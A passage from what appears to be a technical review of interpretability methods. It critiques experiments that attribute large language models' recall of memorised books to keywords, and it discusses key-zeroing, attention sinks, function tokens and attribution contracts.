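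Suppose "said" occurs in 70 of the 78 passages with an average score of 0.1, while "caterpillar" occurs in six with an average of 0.9. Summing the scores gives "said" 7.0 and "caterpillar" 5.4, so "said" would rank higher in the book's list even though LXT scored "caterpillar" nine times as high on average. Characters in *Alice* change from chapter to chapter, so summing could easily push their names down the list. LRP's apparent preference for common words may therefore come partly from summing the scores. Dividing each sum by the number of passages that contain the word would remove this advantage, but a word that occurs in only one passage could then top the list by luck.

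The sum can't fully explain LXT's list. If frequency alone determined the ranking, "the", "and", "to" and "of" would be at the top, but none of them is on the list. Averaging may have lowered their scores. A passage of 512 tokens can contain "the" 25 times, and if one occurrence near the end scores high and the other 24 score low, the average is low. Averaging has much less effect on a word like "might", which occurs once or twice in a passage. The formula therefore favours words that appear in most passages but not often in any of them, and quite a few of LXT's words fit that description.

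The key-projection method uses the same formula and still returns only content words, so LXT's scores must differ from key-projection scores before they are summed. Some of that difference comes from how the key-projection method treats long words. It scores a word by summing its tokens' scores, so if every token scored 0.5, "the" would get 0.5 and a "caterpillar" split into four tokens would get 2.0. Llama 2's small vocabulary splits many unusual words into pieces, so the sum favours them even if their keys are not special. Key values, unlike LRP's relevances, aren't parts of one total, so an average would have been safer.

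### Recall and quality after the perturbation

Dinh and colleagues used five measures, two of them for memory. The first, **ROUGE-L recall**, had already been used to select the passages. It divides the length of the longest shared word sequence, gaps allowed, by the length of the true continuation. If the book has "and of having nothing to do" and the model writes "and of having very little to do", the shared sequence is "and of having to do", and the recall is 5/6. The second, **BERTScore**, matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, using embeddings from a language model, and averages the similarities. A paraphrase can therefore score high with few exact matches.

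The other three measure the general quality of the output. **Perplexity** reflects how improbable a text is, token by token; a perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The **repetition rate** is the share of word sequences of a given length that repeat an earlier one:

$$\text{repetition rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{unique } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total } n\text{-grams}}$$

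The text "she said she said she said" contains five pairs of neighbouring words, but only two distinct pairs, so its rate for pairs is 0.6. **MAUVE** compares a collection of model outputs with a collection of human texts. It groups similar texts and checks whether both collections are spread over the groups in the same way. Because MAUVE needs a large sample, Dinh and colleagues pooled all of a model's books, so it is impossible to see how much the score varied from book to book.

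They plotted the results relative to the undisturbed model and described the differences in words. LXT's keywords caused the largest fall in ROUGE-L recall and BERTScore, followed by the key-projection keywords and then GPT-4o's. MAUVE and the repetition rate were also markedly worse with LXT's keywords than with the other two lists or in the undisturbed model. Repetition rates with LXT's keywords varied widely, most of all in the Llama 2 models.

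Keywords from every list reduced recall more than random words did, except in the two Llama 2 models. There the three lists had almost the same effect, and none clearly reduced recall more than random words did. Dinh and colleagues blame Llama 2's small vocabulary. The small share of heads they perturbed could be another reason, but the share was just as small in GPT-NeoX, which followed the general pattern. The exception matters because the *Alice* lists above, which make the case against LXT so vivid, come from Llama 2 7B, where the experiment gives little evidence that any list contains the cues.

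OLMo 2 gave the clearest result. Zeroing the keys of keywords in all its heads sharply reduced both memory measures, while zeroing those of random words in the same heads had hardly any effect. Dinh and colleagues conclude that this model retrieves its memories almost entirely through keywords. The keywords did matter more than the random words, but this comparison doesn't show that "caterpillar" is a better cue than "had". OLMo 2 may also look extreme only because it underwent the most extreme perturbation.

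### Two explanations for the fall in recall

Perturbing the words LXT chose reduced recall more than perturbing those chosen by GPT-4o or the key-projection method. In a perturbation test, this would usually mean that LXT was the best at finding the tokens on which recall depends. Dinh and colleagues conclude the opposite because the prose was also damaged. They take this damage as a sign that LXT's words support writing in general, and that recall fell because the output as a whole got worse.

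They may be right. A model that has started to write "she said she said she said" can't produce the next line of *Alice*, even if its memory of the book is intact. ROUGE-L recall can't show whether a model has lost the passage or the ability to write sentences.

The damage to the prose could also result from the lost memory. The undisturbed model reproduces the book, so its outputs are human writing and MAUVE starts from an almost perfect match. Once the model can no longer reproduce the passage, it has to generate a new continuation, and MAUVE will probably fall even if the new text is good English by a language model's standards. Repetition would probably rise too, because Lewis Carroll rarely repeats himself in a loop, while models of this kind often do when they continue a text on their own. The list with the strongest effect on memory would then also do the most harm to MAUVE and the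 repetition rate, because it left the least of Carroll's text in the output.

One could separate the two explanations by testing the perturbed model on passages it has never seen. If zeroing "had" and "in" makes it write badly there too, the words support writing in general. If the prose stays as good as before, the damage in the memorised passages came from forgetting. One could also compare the quality of the prose when LXT's words and the key-projection words reduce recall equally, for example by perturbing fewer of LXT's words. The published comparison holds neither recall nor the number of altered positions constant.

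### How many positions each list alters

A list of 20 common words covers far more of a text than a list of 20 rare ones. LXT's list matches 11 of the 57 words in the first sentence of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*: "Alice", "her" and "had" twice each, and "by", "she", "in", "what" and "thought" once each. GPT-4o's list matches five, with "Alice" and "sister" twice each and "bank" once. The key-projection list matches only the two occurrences of "Alice". The perturbation so alters about 19% of the sentence for LXT's list and 4% for the key-projection list.

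Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation grows when a list contains common words, and they treat this as a further sign that LXT picks the wrong words. It also means that comparing the lists can't show which words matter most. If each altered position did the same small harm, whatever the word, LXT's list would still cause the largest fall in recall.

The random control is meant to correct for this by altering as many words as the list does, but its effectiveness depends on how words are counted. If "she" occurs eight times in a passage and counts as one keyword, altering it changes eight positions, while altering a random word that occurs once changes only one. The random words must also come from outside the list, so they can include "had" and "she" for GPT-4o's list but not for LXT's, which contains both. If those words do matter for recall, the control is harder to beat for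 GPT-4o's list than for LXT's.

### Zeroed keys and masked keys

Setting a key to zero makes the attention score zero, which the softmax turns into a positive weight. Dinh and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe it as equivalent to stopping every word in the input from attending to the keyword in the selected heads. Stopping attention to a token requires setting its score to minus infinity.

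Take a head with scores of 2 for "Alice", −1 for "by" and 0.5 for "sister". The softmax gives

$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{2} + e^{-1} + e^{0.5}} = \frac{0.37}{7.39 + 0.37 + 1.65} \approx 0.04$$

as the weight of "by". With its key set to zero, "by" has a score of 0, and its weight becomes

$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{2} + e^{0} + e^{0.5}} = \frac{1}{7.39 + 1 + 1.65} \approx 0.10$$

So the head now attends to "by" more than twice as much as before. Zeroing the key of "Alice" instead would reduce the head's attention to the name from 79 to 33 per cent. In general, zeroing a key reduces attention to tokens with positive scores and increases it to tokens with negative scores.

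This could matter a great deal for a list of common words. Suppose a head gives a character's name a score of 5 and each of 99 other tokens a score of −3. The name gets 97 per cent of the attention. If 40 of the other tokens are function words on LXT's list, zeroing their keys raises each of their scores from −3 to 0. The name's share drops to 78 per cent, and most of the rest goes to words like "had", "in" and "she". These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the actual scores in these heads. But recall could fall in this way because the name gets less attention, even though the experiment altered only function words, so a fall in recall is compatible with names being the real cues.

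There is a further complication. Adding the same number to every score in a head leaves all the attention weights as they were, but it changes what zeroing does:

| Scores for "Alice", "by" and "sister" | Weight of "by" | Weight after zeroing its key |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 3.5 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 2, −1, 0.5 | 4% | 10% |
| −1, −4, −2.5 | 4% | 69% |

The three rows describe heads that behave identically in the undisturbed model. Zeroing has nearly the same effect as masking in the top row, but in the bottom row it makes "by" the token the head attends to most.

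Large common shifts of this kind are realistic. Engineers who compress a model's cached keys and values have to deal with a few dimensions of the keys, called channels, whose values are much larger than the rest. *Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing* (2025) shows a head in which some channels have exceptionally large key values that are fairly uniform across tokens, except at a few tokens, where they are very small. A channel with nearly the same value at every token adds nearly the same amount to every score. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) makes use of this by subtracting a fixed average from all the keys of a head before storing them. This shifts all the scores for a given query equally, so it doesn't affect attention. Setting one token's key to zero, however, removes the shift for that token alone.

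Comparing with the random words removes some of this distortion, because they went through the same procedure. The comparison removes all the distortion only if the two sets of words started with similar scores, and there is no reason to expect "caterpillar" and a randomly chosen "of" to do so.

Even a properly masked key leaves the token's value in place. *SIEVE* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models that process images and text, points out that suppressing a key only redirects attention, so the content remains available if attention changes again. This made little practical difference in its test on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Suppressing keys reduced accuracy on the material to be forgotten from 69.67 to 21.13 per cent, and suppressing values reduced it to 20.06 per cent. Interfering with keys can therefore remove a lot of knowledge from a model's answers, and the problem with the keyword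 experiment is more its choice of zero as the replacement than its use of keys.

### Heads and neurons chosen with GPT-4o's keywords

Dinh and colleagues selected the heads by how strongly their keys responded to GPT-4o's keywords. If the selection worked, it put LXT at a disadvantage, because the experiment looked for effects in the heads most sensitive to names and distinctive nouns. Even in those heads, LXT's words reduced recall the most. The same selection helped the key-projection list, which takes its words from units that respond to GPT-4o's keywords. That list unsurprisingly resembles GPT-4o's more than LXT's does, so the resemblance isn't independent evidence that its words are cues.

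However, the selection probably didn't find anything related to keywords. The published rankings identify heads only by number, with scores averaged over layers. In most of these models, a head's number within its layer has no meaning. Swapping heads 1 and 12 in a single layer of Llama 2, along with their weights, would leave the model's outputs unchanged. The average for "head 1" therefore combines heads that have only their number in common.

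The rankings of single key dimensions, which Dinh and colleagues call neurons, avoid this problem because they specify the layer, the head and the dimension. In each model, a few neurons ranked highest for nearly every book. In Llama 3.1, the same two ranked first and second for all ten books shown. Dinh and colleagues infer that these neurons encode memory as keywords. But they ranked the neurons by the size of their response to keywords, without checking whether the response to other words was smaller. A neuron that has a large value for every token will also rank highest for every book.

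The work on compression makes this a serious possibility. *BitDecoding-FP4* describes the large key channels as persistent and fixed across tokens. *VAR-Q* (2026) measured how persistent they are in models that generate images and video. It took the largest 1 per cent of channels for one prompt and counted how many stayed in that group across all ten prompts. The share was 53 to 62 per cent for keys and 7 to 14 per cent for values. It concludes that large key channels come from the architecture, while large value channels depend mostly on the input. Image models may differ from language models in this respect, but the rankings by book look very similar.

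The positions of the top neurons also suggest that the ranking found channels that are large because of how the models handle word position. Each head in the three Llama models has 128 key dimensions, and 13 of the 15 neurons that Dinh and colleagues show for these models (the top five for each) lie between dimensions 104 and 116. Position handling could explain clustering in such a narrow band, whereas there is no obvious explanation if the neurons had learned to recognise characters in novels. The models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of dimensions in its key, at a speed that depends on the dimension's number. In the widely used Hugging Face version of the code, dimension 50 is paired with 114 and 47 with 111, so the two remaining neurons, at 50 and 47, belong to the same band. The top two neurons in Qwen 2.5, dimensions 48 and 112 of a single head, are also a pair. A ranking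 based on random words would test the position explanation directly. If the same neurons came out on top, they would have no special connection with keywords.

The experiment has no independent standard for what the right keywords are, though "caterpillar" could still be a good guess at a memory cue. GPT-4o read the text without access to Llama 2's weights, so its list shows what seems distinctive about the book but not how Llama 2 recalls it. Matching that list therefore measures plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Even by that standard, the methods differ little in exact matches for *Alice*. The key-projection method found two of GPT-4o's 20 keywords, and LXT found one.

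## The view that function words really carry the context

LXT's high scores for "had" and "could" in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* may be faithful, even though these words mean the same in every book. A transformer changes the vector at each position as it processes a text, so by a late layer the vector at "had" also depends on the words before it. If that vector encodes a character's name, a head that attends to "had" receives information about the character.

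### How content reaches a comma

Suppose a model with two attention layers reads "Alice was tired, so she" (the numbers here are invented). The comma starts with the same embedding it has in every text. In the first layer, a head at the comma gives a weight of 0.6 to "Alice", 0.3 to "tired" and 0.1 to the comma itself, and adds the weighted values to the comma's vector. The second layer computes its keys and values from the updated vectors. If a second-layer head at "she" gives 0.8 of its attention to the comma and 0.1 to "Alice", it receives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 units of the information about Alice through the comma and only 0.1 directly.

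A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a comma can carry information about a name that came before it, but "the" cannot do so for the noun that follows.

Suppose also that each unit of information about Alice adds 10 to the target logit and that nothing else affects it. The logit is then 5.8. Ignoring the way the remaining weights rescale when a token disappears, four measurements give these results:

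| Measurement | Alice | comma |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance by position after the first layer | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Relevance at the input, with constant attention | 5.8 | 0 |
| Fall in the logit if "she" can't attend to the position | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Fall in the logit if the token is missing from the text | 5.8 | 4.8 |

After the first layer, the comma has most of the relevance. LRP then passes that relevance back to the input token "Alice", where the information came from. This counts against the view that LXT's list is right, because LXT scores tokens at the input, where a word that only passes information on shouldn't score highly.

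A function word can still receive relevance at the input by helping to select the information. The comma's query led it to attend to "Alice", and its key led "she" to attend to it. The query and key both depend partly on the comma's own embedding, and AttnLRP passes relevance to them, unlike LRP with constant attention.

The mixing matters more for the experiment in which Dinh and colleagues set keys to zero, because they intervened inside the model. Changing the key at "had" in a late layer interferes with access to the information that has accumulated at that position. Recall could fall most for LXT's words because those positions held information about the book, even if that information originally came from names.

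How much context a position gathers is a separate question. *Tokenized SAEs infusing per token biases* compares a model's internal vector at the end of a text with the vector it computes for the last token alone, and finds a strong cosine similarity at every depth and in models of different complexity. The vector at a comma therefore stays recognisable as a comma's, but it can also hold context. If its comma part has length 3 and its context part has length 1 at right angles to that, its cosine similarity with the comma part is still about 0.95.

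Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much context a token's vectors hold by trying to recover the preceding text from them. They combined the token's vectors from all layers into one and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the text from it. On fragments of Wikipedia, reconstruction worked best from determiners (such as "the") and punctuation, and worst from nouns, in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. This is good evidence that function tokens hold a lot of context, but it doesn't establish that the original model uses that context, since the trained copy may extract information that later layers don't use.

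### The function token hypothesis

Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) propose in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens* that function tokens activate the most useful features of the context and so direct the prediction of the next token. They define function tokens by frequency instead of grammar. They took a sample of a billion tokens and added tokens to the set, most common first, until it covered 40 per cent of all occurrences. This took only 122 tokens, including punctuation marks and line breaks.

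To see what happens at these tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often interpret the features, for example as "Russia" or "speak Chinese". Zhang and colleagues ran 10,000 documents, about 5 million tokens, through Gemma 2 9B with a dictionary of about a million features. They linked a token to a feature if the feature was active at that token at least once. A handful of tokens reached most of the features:

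| Tokens | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 23% | 51% | 37% |
| Full stop, comma, "the" | 37% | 67% | 55% |
| Ten commonest tokens | 49% | 76% | 68% |

The method gives common tokens a large advantage, because a single activation is enough to link a feature to a token. If a feature were active at one position in 10,000, whatever the token, it would almost certainly be linked to a token that occurs 200,000 times, but would have only a 1 per cent chance of being linked to one that occurs 100 times. Frequency can't explain the differences between layers, because the tokens are equally common in all of them. The rise from 49 to 76 per cent fits the idea that function tokens hold more varied content by the middle of the model, though it could also mean that more features are active per position there. Sampling the same number of occurrences of each token would give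 a fairer comparison with content words.

Their case studies trace particular features. In the prompt "Answer the question in Chinese: What is the capital of Russia?", the feature for speaking Chinese first became active at "Chinese" and the one for Russia at "Russia". Later function tokens, including the line break, activated them again. With "UK" in place of "Russia", the same function tokens activated the UK feature instead, so the difference must have come from the context.

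Zhang and colleagues then altered features at the last line break of a prompt. The model normally answered "Japan" when asked where Mount Fuji is. It gave the answer in Chinese when they activated the Chinese feature, and answered "Russia" when they activated the Russia feature. They conclude that features at function tokens drive the output. But the model predicts the first word of its answer from the last line break, so a strong change at that position should affect the answer whatever token is there. LXT's high scores for the last token of each passage had a similar cause.

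Training rewards a model for gathering context at function tokens because the content tokens that follow them are hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues trained two models from scratch and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, for each pairing of function and content tokens. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the loss was 4.27 when a content token followed a function token, equivalent to choosing among about 70 equally likely tokens. It was 3.08, equivalent to about 22 tokens, when a content token followed another content token, and below 2 when the next token was a function token. After "sitting on the", for example, the model has to pick a noun from thousands, so collecting information at "the" that narrows the choice lowers the loss.

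This is a plausible reason for gathering context at "the", but it has two limits. First, a high loss can mean that the next word is uncertain in a way that no amount of training can fix. The larger model's advantage over one with 1.5 billion parameters was also the same, 0.61, whether the content token followed a function token or another content token. Second, the argument only concerns the word straight after "the". Finding out whether later positions use the context gathered there requires a test that interrupts their access to it.

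### Template words in few-shot prompts

Bai, Huang and colleagues had already run such a test in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024). They studied few-shot prompts, which give a few solved examples and then a new case. In a prompt for sorting news, each example might contain "Article:", the text of an article, "Answer:" and a label such as "Sports". They divided the tokens into template words ("Article:" and "Answer:"), stopwords (here punctuation and conjunctions) and content words. The labels always remained available.

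The model first read the whole prompt, so every position could gather information. Bai and colleagues then stopped the new case from attending to one or more types of token. These are the average accuracies of Llama 2 7B on six classification tasks:

| What the new case could attend to | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 70.7% |
| Everything except content words | 66.9% |
| Everything except stopwords | 68.2% |
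| Everything except template words | 37.9% |
| Only content words | 37.9% |
| Only stopwords | 59.4% |
| Only template words | 67.3% |
| No examples in the prompt | 36.0% |

The model did nearly as well without direct access to the content words, although they far outnumbered the others. With access to the content words alone, it did hardly better than with no examples.

Part of this effect comes from format. On a news task with four possible labels, Llama 2 7B scored 0.9 per cent with only content words. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the model must have been producing something other than the labels. "Answer:" shows the model what should come next, which is useful even if that position holds no information from the article. The line break counted as both a template word and a stopword, and it may account for some of the large differences. Gemma 3 4B depended on the template much less.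 On three tasks it averaged 81.4 per cent without template words and 85.6 per cent without content words.

Bai and colleagues also deleted the content words from the prompt before the model read it. If the template words and stopwords had held no content, this would have made little difference compared with masking the content words afterwards. Accuracy was lower in all four models:

| Model | Content words masked after reading | Content words deleted before reading |
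|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 57.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama 7B | 72.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama 13B | 70.6% | 65.1% |
| Llama 33B | 80.1% | 70.4% |

These gaps of 5.5 to 17.9 points are the best evidence here that function tokens relay content. In both columns the model could use the same tokens other than the content words, and it did better if it had read the content words first. Some of the gap may arise because examples without content words are strange. These are also classification tasks, in which the examples mainly define the task, whereas a memorised passage must supply enough information to identify one particular text.

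### Inserted commas and added attention

If function tokens relay context, giving a model more of them might help. Dangal and Shakya tested this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), using four small models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They inserted a comma wherever one content word directly followed another, to approximate clause boundaries. For comparison, they inserted the same number of random content words at random positions. They then measured how the probability of a later target word changed.

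Inserting commas lowered the target's probability less than inserting random words. In GPT-2, with insertions up to 80 tokens before the target, the probability fell by 0.007 with commas and by 0.029 with content words. The differences were also significant at most distances in OPT-1.3B. Commas still made the prediction slightly worse than the original text did in both models, so when Dangal and Shakya write that commas reduce the decline in prediction, they are comparing commas with other insertions.

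LLaMA-3.2-3B came closer to a real improvement. At a distance of 50, the target word moved up an average of 3,294 places in the model's ranking of its 128,000 tokens with commas, compared with 280 places with content words. But such an average can depend heavily on a few words that started very far down the ranking, and the significance test compared commas with no change, not with content words.

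The control matched the commas in number but not in position. A random noun in the middle of a phrase disrupts a sentence more than a comma does, whether or not commas relay anything. Position clearly matters, since inserting the commas at fixed intervals worked less well than inserting them between content words. Isolating the comma's effect would require putting commas and content words in the same places.

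In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya replaced function words with line breaks and compared the damage with that from replacing the same number of content words. Prepositions mattered more than content words at 16 of 21 distances in OPT-1.3B, but at none in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The line break is a poor replacement because it is among the most common function tokens in Zhang and colleagues' count. If "of" can relay content, a line break in its place may too.

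They also tried to strengthen the relay directly by adding a constant to the attention score of every function token, in every layer and head. At the highest setting, attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16 to 24 per cent. Predictions didn't improve significantly in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B they improved at short distances and worsened at long ones. They also worsened in LLaMA-3.2-3B, though that result comes from only two runs.

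Dangal and Shakya found that giving function tokens extra attention didn't help, and they conclude that these tokens contribute through what their internal vectors contain, not through the attention they receive. This can't be literally true, because a later position can only read a vector by attending to it. There may also have been little attention left to add. The constant they used, 2, multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 before the weights are rescaled. If function tokens already had 80 per cent of a head's attention, this would raise their share to about 97 per cent, a relative increase of 21 per cent.

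Their last experiment tested whether a model that pays less attention to distant tokens is worse at retrieving facts from them. Each prompt contained four facts about people with invented names, and the model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. Random guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

| Model | Fall in mean attention from distance 5 to 80 | Success at distance 80 |
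|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 90% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 82% | 84.0% |

Dangal and Shakya report that the decline in attention did not predict retrieval, and they cite the gap between LLaMA and OPT as their strongest evidence. But OPT lost less attention and retrieved more, which is what one would expect if attention did predict retrieval. Comparing distances within one model supports their conclusion better. OPT's success rose from 36 per cent at a distance of 10 to 84 per cent at 80, while its mean attention fell steeply. Greater distances also put more text between the competing facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart, so this comparison isn't conclusive either. Still, it suggests caution about treating average attention as a measure of what a model retrieves.

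### Content words as the source

The case against function words as carriers of context is oldest and clearest in an experiment by O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*. They trained models with the GPT-2 design from scratch on Wikipedia. Each model predicted ordinary text with an extra 512 tokens of earlier context, from which they had deleted certain types of word. They measured the share of the extra context's benefit that the deletion removed:

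$$A = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss with the reduced context, the full context or no extra context. If the losses were 2.92, 2.90 and 3.00, the deletion would have removed 20 per cent of the benefit.

O'Connor and Andreas found that figure when they kept only the nouns and measured the effect on the first 256 tokens after the altered context. Keeping nouns and verbs removed 13 per cent, while keeping only function words removed considerably more. Keeping only named entities and quantities removed 39 per cent. On the next 256 tokens, a model that saw only the content words of the distant context did better than one that saw all of it. They attribute this to less overfitting, because deleting words cannot add information.

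The benefit they were dividing up is small, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens reduced perplexity by only about 4 per cent. The models were also predicting new Wikipedia articles, so the results describe which distant words help with general prediction. Predicting a memorised book may depend much more on exact wording.

Razzhigaev and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They removed stopwords from two benchmarks, and all four of their models did worse. Llama 3 8B fell from 43.0 to 36.5 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 38.8 to 33.1 per cent on BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through a long text. Removing only the articles ("a", "an" and "the") had much less effect, and didn't change this model's BABILong score. For comparison, they didn't test removing content words, which would surely have done more damage.

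To rule out changes in meaning, they also asked GPT-4o to delete only the words that a reader could do without. Accuracy still fell. For two models, it fell more on BABILong than when they deleted every stopword and punctuation mark by rule, even though they had told GPT-4o to delete less. GPT-4o had to copy out texts of up to 4,000 tokens, and it may have lost or altered some of the facts.

The two experiments differ mainly in training. O'Connor and Andreas trained a new model for each kind of deletion, whereas Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted words from the input of models that were already trained. O'Connor and Andreas also tried deleting words without retraining, and deletions that had barely affected performance after retraining now made it much worse. A trained model has learned to process text that contains function words, so it performs badly without them even if they carry no information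 of their own.

This makes the findings compatible. Content words supply most of the information about distant context, and a trained model may gather it at function tokens because they occur regularly and often come just before a word that is hard to predict. A model trained without distant function words can presumably gather the information elsewhere. Even in O'Connor and Andreas's content-word condition, the nearby text was intact, so its function words could have relayed the information from the distant nouns. Bai and colleagues' later results show the same split between supplying and gathering information, since deleting content words hurt performance much more than masking them after the model had processed them.

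### Relays and attention sinks

A token can also receive a lot of attention without passing on any content. An attention head's weights must add up to one, even when no token is useful to it. Models often put much of that weight on the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. Dangal and Shakya measured one by accident when some of their measurements at a distance of exactly 100 tokens fell on the start of the text. Mean attention in LLaMA-3.2-1B at that distance jumped to 3.7 times its level at a distance of 5, so they had to exclude it.

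Zhang and colleagues cite the unusually large activations at full stops, line breaks and the first tokens of a text as evidence for their hypothesis. But the first token can't be relaying context, because it has no earlier words to gather from, which suggests that some of these activations have another cause. A comma in the middle of a passage could be a sink, a relay or both.

Attention weights can't distinguish a sink from a relay, since both receive high attention. Masking or zeroing tokens can't either, because removing a sink forces the head to redistribute its attention to other tokens, whose values may disturb the prediction as much as losing a relay would. Relevance scores are more informative because they account for the values, but LRP with constant attention also gave its highest scores to the opening marker in Achtibat and colleagues' Mount Everest example.

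Swapping vectors between texts would test whether a comma is a sink or a relay. Researchers would replace the internal vector at a comma in one text with the vector at a comma in another, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's answer should change towards the content of the second text if the comma is a relay, whereas the swap should make little difference if it is a sink.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues made swaps of this kind with full stops in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025). They trained GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules. They then replaced the vector at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", and asked whether Ben was purple. In the DeepSeek model, the share of answers that matched the sentence swapped in was just above 20 per cent for swaps in the earliest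 layers, jumped to about 60 per cent at layer 4 and then fell. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. The swaps had little effect on Gemma.

So a full stop can relay the content of a sentence, but whether it does depends on the model and the layer. When Chauhan and colleagues zeroed vectors instead, they found that full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. Zeroing has the drawbacks already described, and a question mark at the end of a prompt is bound to matter in late layers if the model answers from there. The swaps are better evidence, and they don't support a relay in Gemma either.

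A researcher could apply the same swap to memorised books. They would take a model that can recite both *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and *Frankenstein*, and replace the vectors at "had", "in" and the commas of an *Alice* passage with vectors from the same tokens in *Frankenstein*. As a control, they would take the replacements from the same tokens in another chapter of *Alice*. If the model's output shifted towards *Frankenstein* only in the first case, those positions would be carrying information about which book it was reciting.

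## The view that the result depends on what the method is asked to explain

A word can matter to one result and not to another. For *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, "had" could be the right answer to one question about the model and "Alice" to another. Critics and defenders of LXT's word list for the book both assume instead that a given word either mattered to the model or didn't.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, turns this into a general argument. Attribution scores have no fixed meaning, on this account, until the researcher specifies five things, which together make up an attribution contract:

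- the score to explain, such as the logit of a token or the logarithm of its probability;
- what stays fixed, meaning anything that the method leaves at its actual value and doesn't credit;
- the output, which may be one token or a longer span of text;
- the process that generates the text, such as writing from left to right;
- the tokens that may receive credit.

A classifier that labels film reviews has one input and one output, so most of these choices are obvious. When a language model generates text, the word it outputs at one step becomes part of the input at the next, where it may help explain the new output.

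In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". By the time it predicts "noir", its input also contains "Le chien est", the part it has already generated (the generated prefix). These words make an adjective likely, while "black" in the prompt determines which adjective. A researcher could ask at least three questions:

| Question | Output | Held fixed | May receive credit |
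|---|---|---|---|
| What helped to predict this word? | noir | nothing | the prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Which prompt words explain this word? | noir | Le chien est | the prompt |
| Which prompt words explain the sentence? | Le chien est noir | the French sentence | the prompt |

Nguyen illustrates the first two questions with the same model, text and method. The credit goes mostly to "Le chien est" under the first question and to "black" under the second. Holding the French words fixed doesn't completely remove grammar from the scores, since "is" and "French" in the prompt can still receive credit.

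### Credit for the model's own words

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of reading an answer to the first question as an answer to the second. Suppose a model's summary of a document contains an invented fact, and most of the credit goes to the words of the summary just before it. This doesn't show that the document had nothing to do with the error, since a misleading sentence in the document may have led the model to write those words. Even the second question would miss this influence because it takes the earlier words as given, so the researcher would have to explain the longer span that includes them.

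Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to measure how much credit a model's own words receive. OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, answered 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset in up to 16 tokens each. When every token could receive credit, the tokens it had already generated received 29 per cent of the total absolute attribution, the question 25 per cent, and the system prompt 10 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent went to the chat template, the markers that separate the parts of a conversation, and much of that went to the opening marker, an attention sink.

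Nguyen then changed one element of the contract at a time and compared the rankings of the prompt tokens. A Spearman correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Change | Spearman correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Generated prefix eligible or held fixed | 0.63 | 56% |
| Logit or log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 54% |
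| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 43% |

The logit and the log-probability differ because a probability depends on every token in the vocabulary. The gradient of the log-probability of word $w$ is

$$\nabla \log p_w = \nabla z_w - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j$$

The sum is an average over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. An input word that raises every logit equally therefore gets credit when the method explains the logit, but none when it explains the log-probability.

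The lowest correlation in the table, in the last row, depends as much on the method as on what the method is asked to explain. The gradients of a probability and its logarithm differ only by a common factor, $\nabla p_w = p_w \nabla \log p_w$. This factor can't change the order of the words at a single input, so Gradient×Input would rank them identically for both. Integrated Gradients can rank them differently because the factor changes along its path from the baseline. The same applies to the first row. In LRP, making the generated prefix ineligible would delete its scores without changing the order of the prompt tokens. In Integrated Gradients, the order changes because the prompt is now interpolated from the baseline while the prefix is already complete. The sizes of these effects therefore don't carry over to LXT.

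Some of the reordering may also be numerical error. OLMoE can switch experts between the baseline and the real input, and the gradients don't capture the resulting jumps, so the scores don't add up to the change in the logit. In a check on 60 questions, the typical mismatch was 121 per cent of the change with 50 steps and still 47 per cent with 200. Keeping the choice of experts fixed reduced it to 17 per cent with 200 steps. Nguyen doesn't compare two rankings that differ only in the number of steps, which would show how much rankings vary when the method is asked to explain the same thing.

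The scores were still informative. Deleting tokens in order of their scores lowered the output more than deleting them in random order for 91 per cent of the targets. Adding tokens back in score order worked better than a random order for 78 per cent. But Nguyen ran these tests only for the question of what helped to predict the next word. A test of the whole argument would try the ranking for each question on all the questions. If each ranking best predicted the effects on its own question's score, the rankings would reflect real differences between the questions. The experiments also used a single attribution method and short factual answers, which are different from 40 tokens of a recited novel.

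### Asking why one word and not another

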